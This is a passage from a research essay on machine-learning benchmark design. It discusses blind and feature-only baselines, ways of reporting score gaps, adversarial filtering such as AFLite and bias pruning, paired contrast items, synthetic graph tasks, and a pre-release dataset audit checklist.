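Their other main complaint is about unfair comparisons. On PCQM4Mv2, a large molecular dataset, papers on graph transformers kept citing a 2021 result for GINE, a standard GNN, with an error of 0.1195. The best transformer in their table has an error of 0.0832, 30% lower. When they retuned GINE, made it about six times larger and gave it structural features that some of the transformers also use, its error fell to 0.0898, reducing the transformer's advantage to 7%.

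They recommend that every benchmark come with well-tuned baselines that see only the node features, and that researchers state their results relative to these.

One reply is that a dataset can be useful even if it can't show the value of the graph. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) argues more generally that easy problems help researchers find bugs before they spend computing time on hard ones, and that established collections let different groups compare their results. It also says that a collection should not be too easy overall. *GraphBench* (2025), a newer collection, credits the older benchmarks with advancing the field but says they are too limited in scope and scale.

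The debugging argument is sound, since finding a bug doesn't require ranking architectures. The continuity argument is weaker, because results from different papers are often not comparable. An older method without neural networks scored about 52% on Enzymes, and early GNNs often scored over 60%, but some papers from 2023 and 2024 report less than 30% for similar GNNs. Podstawski found two papers whose scores for the same method on the same split of PubMed differed by 12.5 points, apparently with different settings.

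A third defense is that people may just want good predictions on data like these. The overall score is then the right measure, but a simple baseline becomes a serious competitor. In *Community Takes on the Future of Graph Learning*, Frasca, Graziani and colleagues summarize a February 2025 discussion among about 50 researchers. One participant, the position paper's lead author, noted that decision trees with well-chosen features sometimes do about as well as ordinary GNNs and are easier to use. Akula and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise by advising against basing headline comparisons on saturated datasets alone.

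### Ways to report a score

For the three invented models, apparent progress depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose the baseline gets exactly the 600 baseline-solvable items right. It then scores 60%, leaving 40 points of headroom, the distance to a perfect score.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score beside baseline score | 69.0 and 60.0 | 71.8 and 60.0 | 70.0 and 60.0 |
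| Gap | 9.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Gap as a share of headroom | 22.5% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy on the remaining items | 30% | 31% | 40% |

Only the accuracy on the remaining items puts C first. When every model has the same baseline, the gap and the share of headroom rank the models in the same order as their raw scores, because calculating the gap means subtracting a constant from every score, and calculating the share of headroom means dividing every gap by a constant.

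Reporting the full score beside the baseline score is the safest minimum, because it lets readers calculate the gap and the share of headroom. But the two scores don't show which items the model got right. With C at 70% and the baseline at 60%, C could have answered anywhere from 100 to 400 of the items the baseline missed correctly. The share of headroom, 25% for C, is the lower end of that range and understates C's true accuracy of 40% on those items.

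For vision-language models, researchers often compare each model with its own blind score. The ranking can then change, but a gap may shrink for a harmless reason. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 items correctly with the pictures and 30 without, so its gap is 20 points. Its successor knows more facts and answers 48 without the pictures. Ten of the 18 new blind successes are items for which the old model needed the picture. The new model still uses the picture to answer the other ten, and it answers two more that the old model could not. Its full score rises to 60, but its gap falls to 12 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had become worse at using pictures, when it had become slightly better. (These numbers are invented.)

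The gap between a baseline and a full model can also overstate the value of the information withheld from the baseline. On the molecular dataset MolHIV, the position paper reports an AUROC of 63.8% for the GraphConv model without edges and 68.2% with the real chemical bonds. With a fixed pattern of edges unrelated to the bonds, the model scored 67.9%, so nearly all of the 4.4-point gap appeared without any information about the bonds. These scores are averages of only three runs, but they make the gap poor evidence that the bonds matter. The bonds probably do matter, since the GNNs in RINGS, which scored higher on this dataset, did much worse with random edges than with real ones.

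The VSI-Bench scores show that different measures can even give opposite directions for the same change. Asadi and colleagues use the last measure in this table, the blind score divided by the full score.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-blind gap | 10.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Gap as a share of headroom | 14.6% | 22.4% |
| Share of the score kept without video | 70.6% | 78.3% |

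The videos appear to contribute slightly more after training when measured by the gap, much more when measured by the share of headroom, and less when measured by the share of the score kept. The results differ because the gap isn't divided by anything and the two shares have different denominators. The share of headroom rose mainly because a higher blind score left less headroom. This measure becomes unstable near the top of the scale, where a two-point gap is 40% of the headroom for a model that scores 97% with the pictures and 95% without. It also assumes that a score of 100% is possible, which it isn't if some of the answers in the key are wrong. Ratios of raw scores also include lucky guesses.

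Scoring only the remaining items comes closest to testing the claim that a model can combine its sources, but the score depends on which items remain. B-Clean, a method that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes the items that the models under comparison can answer without images. Adding another model to the comparison can therefore change the test set and everyone's scores. The remaining set is also smaller, which makes scores less precise. With 400 items instead of 1,000, the standard error of C's score rises from about 1.4 to 2.4 points. Mislabeled items can also make up a larger share of the remaining set, because a baseline seldom gives the wrong answer that is marked as correct. If 40 of the original 1,000 items were mislabeled and all of them remained, they would make up 10% of the new test instead of 4%.

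## How can a benchmark be built or repaired so that it needs the intended information?

The easiest repair is to delete the items that a baseline can solve, since this needs no new data. But deleting items changes what the benchmark covers and sometimes which models score best. Benchmark designers can instead pair items so that no single source gives both answers, generate data whose labels depend on the intended source, or rewrite the questions and answers.

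### Filtering out predictable items

Many current filters descend from AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a large set of problems about ambiguous pronouns. The procedure fine-tunes a language model on a small part of the dataset, about 6,000 of 53,000 problems in that case, and discards that part. The model then converts every remaining item into a list of numbers. Each round of filtering has three steps:

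1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part, train a linear classifier on the first, and repeat this many times.
2. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of classifiers that labeled it correctly when it was in the test part.
3. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores exceed a threshold.

The rounds continue until too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

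In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used AFLite to reduce the training set of the inference dataset SNLI from 550,000 items to 92,000. They compared the filtered set with a random subset of the same size. Human scores come from the labels that five annotators gave each item.

| | Original | Random subset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
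| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about four of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. Removing items over repeated rounds also contributed to the drop. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

The filtered dataset is clearly harder, but whether it depends more on the premise is less clear. AFLite's classifiers used both sentences, so the filter also removed items that a model could predict by comparing the two. RoBERTa's lead over its hypothesis-only version shrank from 20.6 points to 14.1 after filtering. But if chance is one third, the hypothesis-only version achieved 65% of the full model's above-chance accuracy before filtering and 52% afterwards. The ten-point drop in human performance suggests that the filter also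 removed items that were simply easy, which Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation.

The best sign that AFLite removes real shortcuts is that training on data it has filtered can improve scores on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that judge inference by superficial overlap between the sentences. On one group of HANS items, a model trained on all of SNLI scored 28.2%, one trained on a less strictly filtered version scored 46.3%, and one trained on a random subset of the same size as that version scored 19.6%.

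### Filtering with a blind model

Brown and colleagues use the same loop to remove items that a model can answer without the visual input. Their Iterative Bias Pruning ranks items by a bias score, which measures how well a blind model answers an item after training on other test items. It removes a batch of the highest-scoring items, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats.

The scores need recalculating as questions are removed because each removal changes how common the remaining answers are. Suppose ten counting questions have the answer "2" six times and "3" four times. A blind model learns to answer "2" and scores 60%. Removing all six of those questions would leave four with the answer "3", and a retrained blind model would score 100%. Removing only two of them would leave four questions with each answer, so neither answer would be a better guess.

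To claim that a filter worked, researchers also need a control in which they remove the same number of items at random. Scores on a smaller test set vary more, so a change after filtering may be due to chance. The control shows how large a change to expect if the choice of items made no difference.

Brown and colleagues got their largest improvement from filters they wrote by hand for each question type in VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of rooms. These filters use statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), leaving VSI-Bench-Debiased. The table gives scores for LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on questions made from the same templates.

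| Version | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automated pruning within question types | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |

All three reduced versions are 54% smaller than the original. Ten random removals at the same rate as the hand-written filters gave gaps with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16.7. Automated pruning had a weaker effect, but still a larger one than random removal. A milder version, which removed 19.5% of the questions without balancing the question types, left the gap at 12.4 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal.

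The hand-written filters also discarded questions on which the video helped. Judging from the published scores, the fine-tuned model scored about 64% on the removed questions with the video and 56% without it. Many shortcuts also remain, since fine-tuning on similar questions still raises scores on the debiased set by 11.7 points without the video and 17.4 points with it. The benefit also depends on the model. Across seven models, the gap between scores with and without the video changed by between −0.5 and +6.8 points, and it grew by more than 2.2 points only for the two models with the highest original blind scores.

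Pruning MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, did no better than removing questions at random. When Brown and colleagues pruned 100 of its 847 multiple-choice questions, the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals, it ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points. This fits their finding that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge that models already have. But the same model's gap also barely moved on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so it may be a poor way to detect an improvement.

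### What filtering costs

Filtering can remove most of a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues removed items from 18 visual benchmarks if models could answer them from the text alone, if nearly every model got them right, or if they had faults such as wrong answer keys. After filtering, 15.7% of MMMU remained, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

The remaining items may also test a different mixture of skills. VSI-Bench has easy, medium and hard questions about the relative direction of objects. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium ones but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy questions made up 22% of this group before filtering and 55% afterwards. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 80% of easy, 50% of medium and 40% of hard direction questions right, both before and after filtering. Its average rises from 53% to 64% because the mixture changed. Reporting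 each question type separately avoids this problem, although only 54 medium questions remain.

A filter can also favor some models over others. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on the evaluation items of four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn to represent the items. They compared how the 18 models ranked on each filtered set. When the model under test came from the same pretrained model as the filter, it usually fell several places and never rose. A developer whose model served as the filter would therefore be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

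The rankings also changed a lot with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Since chance is about 33%, the scores were so close together that a few items could change the ranking. Stronger filters also left more items whose labels the original annotators had disagreed about, so comparisons depended more on debatable answers.

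Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several models in one filter might reduce the first of these problems, though not the concentration of disputed labels. Yuan and colleagues' results partly test this, because their text-only filter combined five models. Of those five, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places among 27 models, the largest change of any. GPT-5-Mini fell two, one stayed level and the other two rose slightly. Later filtering stages also contributed to these changes. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98, so in this case filtering affected claims about how good models are much more than claims about which is best.

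Different filters also remove different questions. Brown and colleagues compared their language-model probe with a quicker one based on decision trees. The first removed 200 questions from VSI-Bench and the second removed 1,000, with 68 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

### Pairing items with opposite answers

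When two paired examples share one input but have different answers, no model can reliably get both right from that input alone. *Yin and Yang* (2015) used such pairs for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, adding a slightly altered scene that reversed the answer. VQA 2.0 extended the idea to photographs and to questions with other kinds of answers.

Suppose one picture shows an open umbrella and another a closed one, and both come with the question "Is the umbrella open?" A blind model that always gives the same answer to the same words gets exactly one of the two right. If it answers at random and says "yes" with probability $p$, its chance of getting both right is

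$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Suppose a yes/no question is paired with two images that have opposite answers. A model that ignores the images and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has an expected accuracy of 50% on single items, whatever $p$ is. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right separates guessing from looking much better than scoring single items. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes that always giving the most common answer gets about half of the clip-art items right but none of the pairs.

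These two items still don't require the question. A model that sees only the pictures could learn to answer "yes" for open umbrellas. A second question closes this route:

| Question | Open umbrella | Closed umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Is the umbrella open? | Yes | No |
| Is the umbrella closed? | No | Yes |

Each picture and each question now appears once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", as in the XOR dataset, so a model needs both the picture and the question to beat chance.

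Pair scores can reveal weaknesses that ordinary accuracy does not show. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced VQA 2.0, reports that one model trained on the older, unbalanced data gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. Training on the paired data improved these figures modestly, to 49.4% and 17.7%.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits by hand to existing text items and recorded the new answers. *Competency Problems* later examined two of these edited sets for words that predict the answer. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted it. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited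 reviews had about as many words that predicted the label as the originals.

One likely reason is that the edit can supply a clue. If an editor turns a good review into a bad one by replacing "great" with "terrible", a model that uses only those two words can classify both correctly. The umbrella pair avoids this because the source given to the blind model doesn't change. For inference, the equivalent is to keep the hypothesis fixed and edit the premise.

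Filtering a dataset of paired problems can undo the benefit of pairing. The two problems in a WinoGrande pair differ in a word or phrase that changes what the pronoun refers to. For example, if a statue doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the statue, and if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the filter, AFLite, often removed only one problem of a pair, so slightly more than half of the 12,282 remaining problems had lost their partner. A filter should therefore keep or delete whole pairs.

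### Building data that depend on the graph

An author who generates the data can decide which source determines the label. Katsman and colleagues did this with a Watts–Strogatz graph, a standard network model that places nodes on a ring, joins each to its nearest neighbors and then rewires some of the edges at random. Their version, WS1000, has 1,000 nodes with an average of four neighbors each, and rewires half of the edges. Each node's features are 1,000 random numbers unrelated to the graph.

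The task is link prediction, or predicting whether an edge joins two nodes. The features contain no information about the edges, so a feature-only baseline can't do better than chance. The tuned MLP had an AUROC of 49.1%, where chance is 50%, and the GCN reached 54.7%.

This guarantees that the task needs structure. But because the features are noise, the task can't test whether a model combines features with edges, and a structure-only baseline should do at least as well as a GNN. It is also unclear how much the GCN's low score could be improved, because half of the edges are random and even a perfect method would miss many of them. Katsman and colleagues do not estimate the best possible score.

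They also created versions in which features carry some of the structure. Starting from one node, they moved outwards through the graph and gave each new node the features

$$x_{\text{node}} = \gamma\, x_{\text{parent}} + z$$

where the parent is the neighbor through which they reached the node and $z$ is fresh noise. As $\gamma$ increases, neighbors' features become more alike and the MLP can guess which nodes are joined. Its AUROC rose to about 60% once $\gamma$ reached 0.6. Katsman and colleagues describe this as beating the GCN, but they appear to have tested the GCN only on the version with $\gamma = 0$. The parameter is most useful as a dial. By turning it, a researcher can check whether a proposed test of redundancy between features and edges detects a known amount of it.

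For real data, they recommend link prediction on three social networks. On the Facebook network, the MLP scored 50.3% and the GCN 90.6%, and the gaps on the two Twitch networks were about 25 points. These tests are useful for checking whether a model can use edges, but they don't help answer the harder question of which node classification datasets need a graph, because the links being predicted are themselves part of the graph.

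The more control an author has over the data, the less we can learn from a score about performance on ordinary problems. CLEGR's fictional subway networks prevent a model from answering from memory, and the Twins graphs isolate the pairing of features with positions, but few people need answers about either. Results on a generated dataset are good evidence of whether a model can use a kind of information. Testing whether that ability is useful requires real data, where nobody can be sure which source of information the answer depends on. A benchmark that includes both kinds of data can show whether models that pass the controlled test also do better on the real one.

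### Rewriting questions and answers

Rewriting an item can remove a shortcut without discarding the item. Dishwasher sizes in VSI-Bench are easy to guess because the longest sides average 90 centimeters, with a standard deviation of only about 3. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 72 centimeters with a standard deviation of 56. An author can remove the shortcut by choosing objects whose sizes vary, or by finding dishwashers of unusual size.

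In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied their text-only filter, then added answer options and created a version in which the question appears inside the image. Models scored 16.8% to 26.9% lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

Part of that drop occurs because extra options make a guess less likely to be right, not because the questions depend more on the image. A model that answers half of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. Extra options can also introduce clues to the answer, as they seem to have done in MMLU-Pro.

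When a benchmark puts the question inside the image, a model can still read it and answer from general knowledge, without using the diagram or photograph. The usual blind test can't be run because there is no separate text to give the model. The right baseline instead keeps the words in the image and erases the diagram or photograph.

Making a question open-ended removes the clues in the answer options, but the question itself can still contain clues. VSI-Bench's numerical questions have no options, yet a blind model could still learn shortcuts for them. Training it on the other test items raised its score on the numerical questions from 24.0 to 46.0. That gain is larger than the one on the multiple-choice questions, although the two types are scored differently.

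### Should single words carry any information?

How far to take such repairs depends on what counts as a fault. The strictest standard is the rule in *Competency Problems* that no single word should help to predict the answer. The paper also explains why ordinary datasets so rarely meet it. Suppose "amazing" would naturally appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones, but writers discard a share $r$ of the negative ones because they feel odd. The share of positive reviews among the rest is then

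$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, this is 55.6%. The excess over 50% is only 1.1 standard errors among 100 reviews containing the word, which looks like chance, but it is 11 standard errors among 10,000. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore doesn't reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect and exploit.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing a dataset either leaves some shortcuts or removes what a model could learn. They would rather add contexts such as negation and sarcasm, and build large test sets instead of large training sets. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree models should not learn as defaults.

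Eisenstein argues that a correlation between a word and a label is an artifact worth removing only if changing the word would leave the correct label unchanged. If reviewers in a dataset like pizza and dislike sushi, both "pizza" and "delicious" will predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "delicious" can reverse it. In Eisenstein's model of such sentences, removing both correlations would require half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones to contain a negation, which no natural collection would satisfy. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words the label depends on from words it doesn't.

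Eisenstein's distinction is the better guide for data that should resemble real language, though it requires a judgment about each kind of clue. The objection about destroying what a model could learn is weaker for a benchmark used only as a test, because models can learn the language elsewhere. A test can also meet the strict standard for one source, such as the question, without making the text unnatural. If every question appears equally often with "yes" and "no", no word in the question can predict the answer, and the pictures can stay as they are. A model may still have learned that most refrigerators are about the same height, but it will score no better than chance by relying on that alone.

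### An audit before release

A dataset author could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write down which sources a correct answer should require, and list a baseline for each source alone. For multiple-choice items, include one that sees only the options.
2. Calculate the scores for guessing and for the most common answer. Keep related items together when splitting the data, such as questions about one video or the two members of a pair.
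3. Run each baseline in two ways, prompting the strongest available model and training a smaller one on part of the test set. Let the prompted model guess, and count refusals separately. Tune the baselines as carefully as the full model.
4. Run a full model, then swap one source between items without retraining it. If its score hardly changes, that model isn't using the source, whatever the baselines score.
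5. Read the items that the baselines solve most reliably, one question type at a time, and look for the cause. It may be a lopsided set of answers, a giveaway option or common knowledge.
6. Repair the cause where possible by varying the answers, rewriting the options or adding a partner with the opposite answer. Delete items only when this fails, in small batches and within each question type, and score the rest again after each batch.
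7. Compare the result with at least ten random removals of the same size. Use models that played no part in the filtering, preferably from several developers, and include one stronger than the filter.
8. Have people answer a sample of the remaining items. If they do much worse than before, check for wrong or disputed labels.
9. Publish the baseline scores beside the full scores for each question type, along with the removed items and the names of the models used as filters. Repeat the third step when a stronger model appears, since it may find shortcuts that the earlier ones missed.
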